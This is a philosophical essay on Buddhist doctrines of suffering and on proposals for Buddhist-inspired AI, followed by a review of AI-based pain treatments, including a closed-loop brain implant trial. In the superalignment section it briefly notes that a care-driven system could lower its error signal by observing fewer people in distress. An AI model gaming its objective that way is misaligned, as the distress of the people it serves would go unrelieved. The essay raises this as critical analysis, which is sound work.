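The cured man's preference carries some weight because he has lived in both conditions and can compare them. In the case of craving, the cured man is the awakened person, and a reader who has never met one has to take the comparison on trust. Bhaddiya offers a more modest comparison, since he had been both a king and a monk. But he was glad to lose his fear, which he had clearly felt as a king.

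Harris has a further argument that does not depend on anyone's testimony:

1. Craving wants a lasting thing that will give lasting satisfaction.
2. On the Buddhist view, nothing lasts longer than an instant.
3. So craving never gets what it wants, even while a pleasure continues.
4. To crave without getting what one wants is subtly painful.
5. Therefore every pleasure mixed with craving contains subtle pain.

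This makes the suffering of change "nested", as Harris puts it. A man at a week-long feast overlooks tiny dissatisfactions from moment to moment, then feels an obvious one when the feast ends.

The fourth step does not follow from the third. A desire can go unmet without anyone feeling that it has. Suppose a woman wants a letter to reach her sister and believes that it has, but it is lying in a ditch. Her desire is unmet, but she is not in distress. Similarly, a man might crave something that cannot exist and still enjoy his dinner. Harris is rightly cautious, writing only that one "might" describe the dissatisfaction as subtle pain.

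### Is pleasure only relief from pain?

Some Buddhists reached the same conclusion more directly, by arguing that there are no pleasant feelings at all. Harris suggests that this position may have developed from the subject-related complaints about pleasure, and the opposite position, that some feelings are pleasant, from the object-related ones.

The third verse in the sixth chapter of Vasubandhu's Abhidharmakośa says, in Pruden's translation, that impure things are suffering "whether they are agreeable, disagreeable, or otherwise". This assumes that some impure things are agreeable. In his prose commentary on the verse, Vasubandhu discusses the arguments of opponents who deny this. They cite the Buddha's statement that whatever is felt is suffering, and his advice, which appears in Pali as SN 36.5, that monks should know pleasant feelings as painful.

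The opponents also have two arguments from experience. The first is that nothing reliably causes pleasure. Food, drink and warmth are pleasant in the right amount and at the right time, but unpleasant in excess or at the wrong time. If they really caused pleasure, the opponents say, more of them would not cause pain. The second is that people enjoy these things only when something is already wrong, such as when they are hungry or cold. A porter who moves a load from one shoulder to the other feels pleasure although the load weighs as much as before, and the opponents say that what he calls pleasure is only a change from one pain to another.

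Tibetan teachers still use this reasoning. In the Lama Yeshe Wisdom Archive's *The Suffering of Change*, the speaker takes an example from Tsongkhapa in which someone who has been out in the hot sun steps into cold water and at first finds it pleasant. The speaker argues that such pleasure decreases the longer it goes on because it is really suffering that people have labeled "pleasure."

Vasubandhu defends the reality of pleasure. He answers the first argument by saying that the cause of pleasure is food together with a body in a particular state, not food alone, and that the pleasure returns whenever the two come together again. The opponents' reasoning would also rule out pain. A fire that is unpleasant in summer is pleasant in winter, so nothing would reliably cause pain, and pain would not exist either.

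He answers the second argument with examples of pleasures that don't relieve any pain. A person can enjoy a fragrance without having suffered from its absence, and the pleasures of deep meditation arise in states that contain no pain. When the porter shifts the load to his other shoulder, his body enters a new condition, which is pleasant until that shoulder tires.

Vasubandhu reads the scriptures the same way. He points out that the Buddha explained he called all feeling suffering because of impermanence, and argues that the Buddha would hardly have listed three kinds of feeling if there were only one. He says awakened people turn away from pleasure because it takes effort to get, makes people careless and ends, not because it feels bad.

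His argument is stronger. Relief from discomfort explains well why cold water is pleasant, but it doesn't explain well why a scent is. The fact that a pleasure fades proves little, since a toothache also fades and that doesn't make it a pleasure. His opponents could claim that the scent satisfies a want the person hadn't noticed, but they would then have to explain why an unnoticed want is painful.

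A similar debate took place in Pali. In *Points of Controversy*, a translated collection of disputes between early Buddhist schools, the Gokulikas maintain that all conditioned things are "absolutely cinderheaps". They quote the Buddha's sermon in which everything, including pleasure, is on fire with passion, hate and ignorance. Their Theravada opponent replies with a long list of pleasures that they have to admit exist, from riding and resting to solitude and the happiness of renunciation. When they quote the line that the impermanent involves suffering, he doesn't dispute it but asks whether generosity and virtue produce bitter results. He evidently believes that a thing can be impermanent, and so involve suffering, without being unpleasant.

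Vasubandhu also has to explain why the first noble truth mentions only suffering if pleasure is real. He reports one answer, that it mentions only suffering because life contains so little pleasure, just as people name a heap of beans after the main kind even when a few of another kind are mixed in. That answer depends on a count that nobody has made. His own answer, which needs no count, is that awakened people see all conditioned existence, including its pleasures, as suffering because it is conditioned.

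### The Buddha and the king

In MN 14, the Buddha claims to enjoy more pleasure than a king, which suggests that he didn't condemn pleasure. Some Jain ascetics practising severe self-torment tell him that people reach happiness through pain, not pleasure. Otherwise, they say, King Bimbisara of Magadha would reach it, because he lives more pleasantly than the Buddha does. The Buddha asks whether the king could sit without moving or speaking and feel nothing but pleasure for seven days and nights, or even for one. The ascetics admit that the king couldn't. The Buddha says that he himself can, and they concede that he lives in greater pleasure than the king.

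Framarin and Harris describe two ways to reconcile the Buddha's pleasure in meditation with Buddhist criticism of pleasure. Buddhists may distinguish between good and bad pleasures and criticize only pleasures of the senses. Or they may hold that all pleasure is good in itself, and that sensual pleasure is bad only because it stimulates harmful craving. Framarin and Harris point out that the Buddha's pleasure in meditation does not stimulate such craving.

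On either account, pleasure can help end suffering. In the same discourse, the Buddha recalls that before his awakening he already understood the dangers of sensual pleasure, but could still be drawn back to it until he found a pleasure that did not depend on the senses.

SN 36.11 still applies to meditative pleasure as well as sensual pleasure. After explaining his statement about feeling, the Buddha describes the *absorptions*, a series of increasingly deep states of concentration. Joy ceases in the third absorption, and feeling ceases at the end of the series. So even the bliss of meditation is conditioned and stops, and it is "within suffering" like every other feeling. The Buddha can consistently say this about a pleasure he also boasts of, provided that "within suffering" does not mean "unpleasant". MN 14 is therefore a good objection to the Gokulikas and to the opponents in Vasubandhu's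 commentary, but it does not weaken the argument from impermanence.

### What is wrong with a neutral feeling?

The complaints about pleasure don't apply to neutral feelings, such as the feel of a sleeve on an arm. Nobody guards that feeling, craves more of it or grieves when it stops. The Buddha seems less critical of neutral feeling than of pleasant or painful feeling. In SN 36.5 (translated by Nyanaponika in *Contemplation of Feeling*), monks should know pleasant feelings as painful and painful feelings as a thorn, but neutral feelings only as impermanent. The accompanying verse calls neutral feeling "peaceful".

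Buddhist authors give two reasons for counting pleasant and neutral experience as suffering, one of which is that it is unstable. Harris quotes Aryadeva, a philosopher of about 300 CE, who asks how anyone could see how vast the causes of even a single effect are and not be frightened. Nobody controls or understands these causes, so they may replace a neutral experience with a painful one at any moment. Harris compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire its staff, where the job is unsatisfactory even on days when nobody is fired.

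The comparison is persuasive partly because the staff have heard the threats and are worried. But insecurity can also be bad for someone who doesn't feel insecure. An employee whose manager has secretly put her on a list for dismissal is in a bad position even while she happily eats her lunch.

But the causes that may turn a neutral moment into pain may also turn it into joy, and a person in pain has reason to be glad that her condition is unstable. Awakening does not end this instability either, since an awakened person can still step on a splinter. To show that the instability of ordinary experience is worse, one has to add something like Asanga's point about dormant anger and craving, which make pain more likely. The argument then depends on the state of the person's mind, as the revised argument about pleasure did.

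The other reason is that a neutral moment helps to cause later pain. Every event is a condition for countless future events, some of them painful. This reason also needs narrowing, because the same event is a condition for future pleasures and perhaps for awakening. The Buddha describes a more specific route in SN 36.6, also in Nyanaponika's translation. When someone does not understand how feelings arise and end, a tendency to ignorance underlies his neutral feelings, an idea that resembles Tao-sheng's link between neutral feeling and stupidity. Someone who hardly notices a neutral state learns nothing from it and may seek excitement out of boredom. He may also cling to the peace itself, which according to a verse in SN 36.3 is enough to keep him in the round of rebirth.

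This account reasonably explains how neutral feeling can lead to trouble, but it does not show that the trouble is inevitable. Nyanaponika himself observes that many faint impressions each day end as bare feelings, with no emotional reaction. He takes this as evidence that feeling need not lead to craving.

It is also odd to call something suffering because it causes suffering, but Buddhaghosa has separate terms for the two. The passage quoted in *not self* (2009) lists "indirect suffering" and "direct suffering" alongside the three forms. Buddhaghosa reserves "direct" for painful feeling. The other things he lists under the first noble truth, such as birth and aging, are indirect because they are the basis for pain. So a Buddhist who calls a pleasant or neutral moment suffering may mean only that it belongs to a process that produces pain.

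### Suffering that nobody notices

If neutral experience is suffering, most people are suffering without knowing it. Vasubandhu's commentary on the same verse compares this conditioned suffering to an eyelash, which goes unnoticed on the palm of the hand but causes discomfort and pain in the eye. Foolish people are like the palm and do not perceive the suffering, while the wise are like the eye and are greatly distressed by it.

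An obvious objection is that suffering nobody notices isn't suffering. The simile as it stands seems to support this. An eyelash on the palm does no harm, so it is sensible to leave it there. If gaining wisdom is like moving the eyelash to the eye, then wisdom causes the pain.

Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, raises a closely related objection from within Buddhism, though he is wary of sensual pleasures and compares them to honey on a razor's edge. In the ninth chapter of his guide to the bodhisattva's way of life, he considers the claim that suffering continues beneath a strong joy that drowns it out, and asks how something nobody experiences can be a *feeling*. His opponent suggests that the suffering remains in a subtle form. In the Tsadra Foundation's version, Shantideva answers that if the person feels joy, any subtle remainder must be a subtle form of joy. The commentary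 on the next verse, also from the Tsadra Foundation, concludes that if no suffering arises during the joy, people who insist that it is really there are clinging to an idea.

In these verses, Shantideva aims to show that feelings, including pleasures, have no independent reality, so he is not defending ordinary enjoyment. His question is still a serious problem for anyone who claims that a happy person is in unfelt pain, including the relief theorists and, in his boldest claims, Harris.

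One possible answer is that people can feel something without attending to it. A person working in a kitchen may not notice the refrigerator's hum until it stops, and only then realize that it had been bothering her. Craving might likewise be a strain that people recognize only when it lifts. This would explain why contented people do not report it. It would also make the claim partly testable, since people whose craving had weakened should feel relief. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a convert who remembers his old life as a strain may be influenced by what he now believes.

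Engle's remark about helplessness suggests the other answer, which is that conditioned suffering isn't a feeling at all. High blood pressure is bad for a man even if he feels well, and a doctor who tells him about it may frighten him but doesn't make him ill. If conditioned suffering is like this, the eyelash simile makes better sense, because the wise are distressed at discovering something that was already dangerous. Buddhaghosa uses the term "concealed suffering" for things like earache and toothache, which other people can discover only by asking, so it doesn't cover a man who has no symptoms to report.

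This second answer avoids Shantideva's objection, which applies only to feelings. But it makes a calm hour of meditation suffering only in the sense that a man with high blood pressure is unwell even when he feels fine. Anyone who calls that hour suffering has to show that the danger is real, and the meditator's report of how she felt can't settle whether it is.

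## Which form do proposals for a Buddhist-inspired AI have in mind?

Proposals for a Buddhist-inspired AI usually concern distress, which is painful suffering, or unmet goals, which don't exactly match any of the three forms. Most leave open whether a calm, contented hour counts as suffering, though anyone who builds a machine to reduce suffering has to decide this. One philosopher names conditioned suffering, but he leaves ending it to people.

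Few proposals exist yet. Travagnin (2026) observes in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that Buddhists mostly use AI as end-users, for study and spiritual practice, and put far less effort into shaping it.

### What AI should be for

In *How Buddhist Principles Can Help Shape a More Ethical AI*, Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, looks for a theory behind the ethical guidelines for AI. One inventory had counted 167 sets of guidelines by 2020. He complains that they list principles without explaining why those principles belong there. The Thai government's guidelines, for example, put economic competitiveness first.

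He prefers Buddhist ethics to utilitarianism because the suffering that Buddhism aims to end includes "the suffering of conditioned existence", whereas utilitarianism, in his view, attends only to pleasure. He gives the Pali term, so he clearly means conditioned suffering. He writes that people end it by realizing emptiness, the absence of any inherent nature in things. This fits the narrow reading but not the wide one, since a change in someone's understanding would not stop things from arising and passing away.

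The realization has to happen in a person. Hongladarom offers it as a foundation for rules about AI and doesn't ask an AI system to produce it. In an earlier essay for MIT Technology Review, *What Buddhism Can Do for AI Ethics*, he asks that AI decrease pain and suffering. A machine could attempt that, but the phrase most naturally means painful suffering. He goes further in a 2022 interview with The Good Robot, *Soraj Hongladarom on Machine Enlightenment*, which discusses why people need to aim for enlightenment with machines. On the narrow reading, enlightenment would end conditioned suffering, but it is much harder to specify than pain relief.

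Hongladarom also hopes that people of every culture could accept his foundation, since everyone wants to be happy and avoid suffering. An example he borrows from the political philosopher Michael Walzer counts against this. Someone watching foreign demonstrators on television may sympathize with their signs for "justice" and still disagree with them about what justice requires. The same could happen with "suffering". Almost everyone agrees that a toothache is bad, but far fewer would agree that a pleasant afternoon is unsatisfactory because the person enjoying it misunderstands reality. Hongladarom can reply that emptiness is a fact about the world, which all cultures share, but people would still have to be persuaded of it.

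Promta and Himma (2008), in *Artificial intelligence in Buddhist perspective*, had asked the more basic question of whether there is a legitimate purpose for creating AI. They contrast building AI to satisfy the senses and the instinct to survive, as people build most tools, with building it to help people rise above those desires. They argue that Buddhists should prefer the second purpose, because rising above those desires leads to the end of suffering.

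A machine that finds someone a cheaper beach holiday satisfies a desire and may make her happy, but it doesn't reduce the suffering of change and could add to it. A machine meant to reduce craving would have to leave her less dependent on the holiday. Since Buddhists regard craving as the cause of suffering, this aim covers the suffering of change and, on the narrow reading, conditioned suffering as well. It would also be an unusual product to sell, because its purpose would be to make its owner want less.

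In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) worries about a world in which AI satisfies desires extremely well, and he warns against promises of "nearly effortless satisfaction and frictionless choice". His worry makes sense if satisfied people can still have dukkha. Anyone who thinks of suffering as frustrated desire will find it hard to see what is wrong with such a future.

### Suffering as a gap

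Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, give the most precise definition of suffering in any of these proposals. The group, which includes a scholar of Buddhism, an AI researcher and a biologist, wants an account of intelligence that applies equally to bacteria, dogs, people and machines. They build it from three definitions:

- *Stress* is the difference between a system's current state and its optimal state.
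- *Care* is concern for relieving stress.
- *Intelligence* is the capacity to identify stress and seek its relief.

They call "stress" a compelling translation of *duhkha*. Thanissaro uses the same English word, but he doesn't define it as a gap.

A bacterium with too little sugar around it is under stress in this sense, and it swims to find more. A dog can care about more than a bacterium can, though probably not about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months. Doctor and colleagues use the term *cognitive light cone* for the region of space and time within which a creature can care about things. The region grows when the creature starts to respond to the states of others as it does to its own.

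The *bodhisattva*, who in Mahayana Buddhism vows to reach awakening for the sake of all beings, has the largest possible region of care. Taking the vow does not immediately increase what a person can do, but it commits her to care about everyone, everywhere, for all time. Doctor and colleagues recommend the vow as a design principle for AI.

In proposals for a Buddhist-inspired AI, stress has a ready counterpart in machine learning. Engineers train many systems with a *loss function*, a number that measures how far an output is from the right one, and others with rewards and penalties. In both cases, a gap between actual and desired results drives the system to change. Stress can also pass between systems. One system sends a signal, another responds, and the response lowers the first system's stress, as when a parent brings a bottle to a crying baby. This depends on a shared code, since a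 parent who doesn't know what the cry means may bring a blanket instead.

Doctor and colleagues never mention the three forms of dukkha, so a reader has to compare their definition with each form. Painful suffering fits the definition well because a man with a burned hand is in one state and would much rather be in another.

The suffering of change fits the definition only in part. A woman on the second day of her holiday is where she wants to be, so there is no gap between her current state and her optimal one. On the train home, the gap is large. The definition therefore covers her loss but not the pleasure that led to it. However, Doctor and colleagues add that the optimal state can change. If she starts wanting a third week while she is still enjoying the beach, a gap opens then, and that is close to what Buddhists mean by craving.

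The proposals describe something close to conditioned suffering, but their concept of stress doesn't match either reading of that term. They describe *duhkha* as a continuous state that compels beings to act, and say that in a world of stress "existence equals dissatisfaction". Buddhaghosa's definition of conditioned suffering includes even a pebble, which has no goals and so no stress. The narrow reading requires craving, which an awakened person doesn't have. Yet if he hasn't drunk all day, he has less water in his body than he needs, which is stress, and he closes the gap by drinking. "Stress" therefore applies equally to thirst and to craving, and the Buddhist account of suffering depends on telling them apart.

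Stress also doesn't have to be felt. Doctor and colleagues say that a system can pursue goals without any high-level self-awareness. For example, a thermostat in a cold room works to close the gap between the actual temperature and the set one, but people don't generally think it suffers.

An agent can close the gap between the world and its goal by changing the world or changing the goal. The Buddha's instruction to abandon craving is mostly advice to change the goal. Doctor and colleagues raise the possibility of dissolving goals, which they say would dissolve the self, but they recommend enlarging goals to include the lives of other beings.

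They openly accept that greater intelligence does not bring less stress, because a system that cares about more things has more problems to solve. They write that the growth of intelligence "can in itself never deliver any lasting peace". The bodhisattva takes on this endless work gladly. A machine built on the same principle would relieve other people's stress but would always have stress of its own.

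It is harder to decide what counts as optimal for somebody else. Doctor and colleagues imagine the bodhisattva wishing for beings to have whatever makes them flourish. The leper in the Buddha's simile wants to burn his sores over hot charcoal. The machine should bring him more charcoal if his wishes define his optimal state, but if his health defines it, the machine should take the charcoal away, and his stress will rise, at least for now. The definition of stress is compatible with both answers, so we can't use it to choose between them.

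### Other people's distress as an error

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) build on this work. They doubt that rules imposed from outside can control a machine far more intelligent than its makers, and want to build moral concern into the way it models the world. They propose four principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (seeing the line between self and other as a construction) and boundless care. Boundless care gives the system the aim of reducing the suffering of all beings.

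They express the principles in terms of *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to keep its errors small by revising its predictions or acting on the world. A goal works like a prediction. Someone who wants a warm room in effect expects one, and lights a fire to make the room match that expectation. The quantity the system keeps low is called *free energy*.

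For boundless care, their formula amounts to:

$$F_{\text{care}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln q(s,w,u) - \ln p(o\mid s,w,\gamma_w) - \ln p(s,w\mid u) - \ln p(u)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the system's own state, $w$ is the well-being of others, $u$ is a course of action and $o$ is what the system observes. The term $q$ is the system's current estimate of $s$, $w$ and $u$, and $\mathbb{E}_{q}$ is the average over that estimate. The terms with $p$ come from the system's model of the world, including the outcomes it is set to expect. Free energy is high when the estimate fits the model poorly. The weight $\gamma_w$ sets how strongly evidence about other people's well-being influences the system, and Laukkonen and colleagues raise it for signs of distress. If the system expects people to be well and someone cries out, the cry counts as an error, and the system acts to correct it.

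They also suggest a plain-language version for a chatbot. Some developers train a model to criticize and revise its answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. The proposed clauses for such a constitution include "Regard others' suffering as your own misalignment signal".

The proposal addresses painful suffering, because the system detects distress. The proposal's example of a moral failure is a climber so determined to reach the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber. A contented holidaymaker shows no distress for the system to detect. The equation alone doesn't ensure that even distress falls, since a system can also reduce its errors by observing fewer people in trouble, just as a nurse can encounter less distress by avoiding the noisy end of the ward.

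Laukkonen and colleagues discuss ideas closely connected with conditioned suffering. They mention dukkha, which they translate as "dissatisfaction", alongside impermanence and non-self, and they discuss ignorance, but they apply these ideas mainly to the machine's mind. For example, they express emptiness by raising the system's prior beliefs to a power, as $p(s)^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 1, the beliefs count in full. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the expression approaches 1 whatever the beliefs are, and only new evidence matters. A system with a low $\alpha$ holds its goals loosely, so it is less likely to pursue one of them at everybody's expense.

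These proposals would treat something like ignorance in the machine and relieve distress in the people it looks after. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against "dumb compassion", which tries to help without insight into the fundamental causes of distress, and say that true compassion addresses suffering at its root. To do that, a system would need to detect the root cause as well as the distress, but the weight $\gamma_w$ only makes it more sensitive to the distress.

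GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, performed better on the AILuminate benchmark when prompted to reflect on the four principles. AILuminate tests whether a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous answers, so the result is some evidence that contemplative prompts make answers safer. It isn't evidence about any form of suffering, because the benchmark doesn't measure how anyone feels.

### Suffering as one concern among several

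The proposals so far treat the relief of suffering as the main aim. *PRISM* (Diamond, 2025) spreads moral concern over seven "basis worldviews", which run from immediate survival through social norms and rational thought to "nondual thinking". A language model answers a question from each viewpoint, combines the answers and then works on any remaining conflicts. The method borrows from the economic idea of *Pareto optimality*, a state in which nothing can improve by one standard without getting worse by another. Diamond wants no viewpoint to lose out disproportionately.

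Buddhist ethics, understood as reducing dukkha by moderating craving, could be one of the concerns in such a balance, but it would then be weighed against the very drives it aims to moderate. Suppose a man asks whether to take a second job to pay for a bigger house. One viewpoint values the house for safety, another for standing among his neighbours, and a third treats his wish for it as the problem. A balanced answer might recommend a slightly smaller house than the one he wants. That could be sensible advice, but a Buddhist teacher would hardly treat craving as an interest that deserves weight. PRISM is also a method for settling moral conflicts in text, and it doesn't require measuring what the man feels.

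*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the contemplative proposal, moves further away from reducing suffering as the goal. It argues that AI safety research has concentrated too much on preventing harm. It compares this to the period when psychology studied mental illness and neglected the good life, and to negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing pain matters more than promoting other goods. It calls for AI to support *flourishing*, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships, and which it distinguishes from the mere absence of distress.

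They therefore agree with traditional Buddhists that removing pain isn't enough, but for almost the opposite reason. They want people to have more of the good things in life, while the doctrine of the suffering of change concerns what is wrong with those things. Their list of good things includes close relationships, but Asanga puts separation from what is pleasing under the suffering of change. A system that helped a woman make a dear friend would improve her life by their standard, but she could then suffer from losing that friend.

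The two views can still be reconciled, because Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing is. They allow a user to authorize a system to bring her everyday actions into line with her deeper goals. A Buddhist could ask for help with craving, and someone else could ask for help planning better holidays. Letting users choose also eases a difficulty with the purpose that Promta and Himma prefer, since a machine designed to weaken people's desires is alarming if they haven't asked for it.

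### What teachers and sceptics say

Buddhist teachers who discuss technology usually ask for something more general. 84000's *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics* describes a weekend workshop in San Francisco where AI researchers and Buddhist scholars discussed how ideas about the mind, ethics and non-harming could guide AI. In *Buddhist ethics in the age of technology*, the teacher Aggacitta asks that technology benefit humanity as a whole and alleviate suffering, without adding to harm or inequality. The same discussion praises virtual reality as an aid to mindfulness training, because a review found that it helped reduce anxiety and depression and improve sleep. These benefits relieve painful suffering, although the training comes from a tradition with larger aims.

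Sceptics tend to doubt the people who build AI more than any particular design. A Tricycle essay on whether artificial compassion is possible blames the race to develop AI largely on capitalistic and power-hungry interests and on people's competitive habits of mind. In Buddhist terms, the builders are themselves driven by craving. Some sceptics reject the technology itself. The Digital Orientalist's *Buddhism and AI* (2026) is by a scholar who once thought AI could greatly help historical research but has since moved to "active rejection".

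The sceptics' objection about the builders' motives is weak against a machine meant to relieve painful suffering and much stronger against one meant to relieve the suffering of change. Morphine dulls pain even if the company that makes it cares only about profit, and the patient can confirm that it does. But a company that sells relief from craving may earn more from customers who keep wanting things.

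A commentary from Buddhistdoor Global objects to narrow definitions of dukkha. Citing tension between the US and China, economic inequality and the climate crisis, it argues that dukkha is "so much more than simply wanting things". This is a fair objection to defining suffering as an unmet goal, but the commentary doesn't offer engineers anything else to measure.

### The proposals compared

Only Hongladarom's entry in the table uses a form of dukkha that the author names. The other entries are based on what each proposal would have a system detect or change.

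| Proposal | Stated aim | Form covered | Signal the system would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hongladarom | Base the ethics of AI on ending all suffering | Conditioned suffering, by people's own insight; painful suffering where AI itself is to reduce pain | None, since the proposal concerns rules for people |
| Promta and Himma | Use AI to rise above sense desires, not just to satisfy them | Suffering of change; conditioned suffering on the narrow reading | None specified; it would need a sign of craving |
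| Doctor and colleagues | Widen a system's care to the stress of all beings | Painful suffering; the suffering of change once a loss or a new want opens a gap | The gap between current and optimal states, or another system's signal of it |
| Laukkonen and colleagues (2025) | Build a drive to reduce all beings' suffering into AI | Painful suffering | Signs of distress, treated as errors |
| Diamond | Balance seven moral viewpoints | No form in particular; craving could be one concern | Answers written from each viewpoint |
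| Laukkonen and colleagues (2026) | Support flourishing as users define it | Painful suffering in part; the others only if users choose them | Measures of well-being and users' own goals |

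## Can an AI system reduce painful feeling?

Most of the Buddhist-inspired proposals would have a machine respond to distress, and some machines already relieve it. A team in San Francisco has built a brain implant that estimates a patient's pain from electrical activity and stimulates the brain when the estimate rises. The five patients who received it reported much less pain. Chatbots have eased depression in larger trials, though it is doubtful whether they help more than other kinds of conversation. Relieving pain and easing depression both count as reducing painful suffering, because Buddhaghosa's definition includes bodily and mental pain.

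### Three ways to relieve a toothache

Suppose a man has an infected tooth. A dentist can clear the infection, which removes the cause of the pain, or inject an anaesthetic, which blocks the signal. A friend can help him stop lying awake imagining that the pain will never end, which changes his response to it.

If the infection has gone by the next morning, he needs no more help. If he had only the anaesthetic, it has worn off, and the infection may have spread while he couldn't feel it. If he has only learned to worry less, the tooth hurts as before, but he can use what he learned on the next toothache.

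Painful feeling easily passes the first two tests of a target. A machine can observe signs of it in what the man says, how he chews and how he sleeps, and treatment can change the infection, the signal and his response. Checking the result is harder. In *Personalized Brain Stimulation for Chronic Pain*, slides for a briefing to the US Congress, Shirvalkar (2024), a neurologist who helped develop the San Francisco implant, wrote that "there is no objective measure of pain".

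Doctors and nurses can still check a rating against other signs, as the nurse did after the operation, so readers of any trial have reason to ask what changed besides the ratings.

### Removing the cause

An AI system that helped doctors find tumours earlier might prevent a great deal of pain without measuring it. Its success would be fairly easy to check, since a scan can show whether a tumour has gone. Many painful conditions have no such definite sign. For example, doctors call most low back pain "non-specific", meaning that they can't trace it to a particular disease or injury.

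*Artificial Intelligence-Based Physical Therapy Interventions for Non-Specific Low Back Pain* reviews five randomised trials of AI-based exercise programmes, with 1,939 participants in total, and combines the pain scores from the three that provided usable figures. People who used the programmes ended up 0.72 points lower on a zero-to-ten scale than people in the comparison groups. The smallest difference that usually matters to a patient is one point. Scores on a questionnaire about everyday disability improved by about one point, but an improvement of two to four points would be needed to matter. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as low for pain and very low for disability.

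selfBACK, an app that sends people weekly advice on managing their back pain, had a similar effect. In a trial summarized in *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management*, its users scored 0.79 points better on a disability questionnaire after three months than the comparison group.

Even these small benefits may not come from removing a cause. Exercise might lower someone's pain score by strengthening her back, or by making her less afraid of bending down, which would be a change in her response.

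### How the implant works

Pain normally alerts a person to damage in the body. Shirvalkar, Veuthey and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain*, explain that pain can stop serving this purpose and become a lasting disorder, through mechanisms that are still unclear. There may then be no injury left to treat.

Ed Mowery, a guitarist from New Mexico, had tried almost every other treatment before he joined the San Francisco trial. He had undergone about 30 major operations and at one point took 17 medications a day, according to Oman Observer's *Treating chronic pain is hard. An experimental approach shows promise* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. He couldn't walk or sit for more than ten minutes.

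The trial used *deep brain stimulation*, in which surgeons place wires in the brain that carry a small current. US regulators approved this treatment for chronic pain about 40 years ago, but withdrew approval a few years later because the results were inconsistent. The San Francisco implant is a *closed loop* system, which runs only when the patient's brain activity indicates pain, whereas conventional stimulation runs continuously or on a schedule.

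A thermostat's sensor comes ready made, whereas the San Francisco team has to build a new one for each patient:

1. *Mapping.* Surgeons insert temporary electrodes, and the patient spends ten days in hospital. The team stimulates and records from around 14 places in the brain, looking for places where current relieves pain and places where activity rises and falls with it. These differ from one patient to another.
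2. *Recording.* Some weeks later, surgeons implant four permanent wires. Each half of the brain gets one for recording and one for stimulation, connected to a device under the collarbone.
3. *Estimating pain.* The patient goes home and regularly rates the pain. A machine-learning program compares the ratings with the recordings and finds the patterns that accompany high and low pain in that patient. It can then estimate pain from brain activity alone.
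4. *Stimulating.* When the high-pain pattern appears, the device delivers current, and when the pattern fades, it stops. The program also adjusts for sleep. Across the patients, stimulation was on between 7% and 55% of the time.
5. *Correcting.* If the device misses bad episodes or switches on for no reason, the patient's ratings reveal the error, and researchers can adjust the program. Shirvalkar says it took about a year to get Mowery's brain signals to activate his implant reliably.

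Moving from the first step to the second requires finding the same signals again after a second operation. Leriche, Wozny and colleagues (2026), in *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation*, checked this in five of the trial's participants. The permanent electrodes lay on average 2.1 millimetres from the temporary ones. In all 17 brain regions they examined, the strongest rhythm in the new recordings was within one cycle per second of the old one. Because they compared recordings that patients had made at the same level of reported pain, the result shows that a region's signal is stable, but not that the pattern indicating pain is equally stable. They leave that question to future work.

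Because of the third and fifth steps, the brain signal can't serve as an independent check on the patient's ratings. The program learns to predict those ratings, so its estimate reproduces any errors in them. If a stoical man always rates severe pain as "four", the program will learn to estimate four when he is in severe pain. The estimate is still useful because it is available every second of the day, and nobody could ask him for ratings that often.

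### What the implant achieved

The trial had six patients. Three had pain after a stroke, one had nerve damage from chemotherapy, one had a spinal cord injury, and one, Mowery, had complex regional pain syndrome. One of the stroke patients got little relief during mapping and left the trial. The other five patients received permanent implants.

*Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain* (2025), the team's own account, describes a double-blind crossover trial in five patients with different conditions. Each patient received real stimulation for one period and sham stimulation for another, so the two could be compared within the same person, which suits such a small and varied group. Real stimulation worked better than sham, and the benefit lasted up to three and a half years. The paper is a preprint, so independent experts had not reviewed it before publication.

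Reports of the trial give slightly different figures and describe the sham differently. The Oman Observer reports that average daily pain fell by about 60% with real stimulation, and that the sham, which it describes as inactive stimulation, had almost no benefit. Lindell's *Experimental Brain Implant Gives Long-Term Relief from Chronic Pain* reports a 50% fall in pain intensity and says that pain rose with the sham, which it describes as stimulation outside the best area. The type of sham matters because a patient who could feel the real current might notice an inactive sham and guess which treatment he was getting.

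Some of the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's rating. Lindell reports that patients' step counts rose by 18% after real stimulation and by 1% after the sham. Two patients later stopped all their opioid and pain medication, and two others cut down sharply. Patients may rate their pain low to please a researcher, but they are less likely to walk further for months or give up opioids for that reason. These changes make it quite likely that the patients' pain really fell.

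The long follow-up is weaker evidence than the blinded comparison. The team followed patients for 22 months on average but compared the implants with sham during only one phase. For much of the rest, patients knew they had working implants and hoped the implants would help.

The trial also doesn't show whether the estimate of pain was needed. UCSF's outline of the study, *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain*, describes a plan to test the closed loop against either conventional stimulation or sham, but the trial had no comparison with stimulation that runs continuously, at regular intervals or at random. Choosing the right place in each patient's brain may account for most of the benefit, with the AI adding little. According to Shirvalkar, the trial shows that personalized stimulation is possible and can help people, but it is "not proof that it's necessary".

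The treatment has serious risks. One patient had an infection after surgery and lost the device on one side of her brain. Another had trouble speaking for several months, and Mowery had a brief seizure during the mapping. The researchers found no harm from the stimulation itself.

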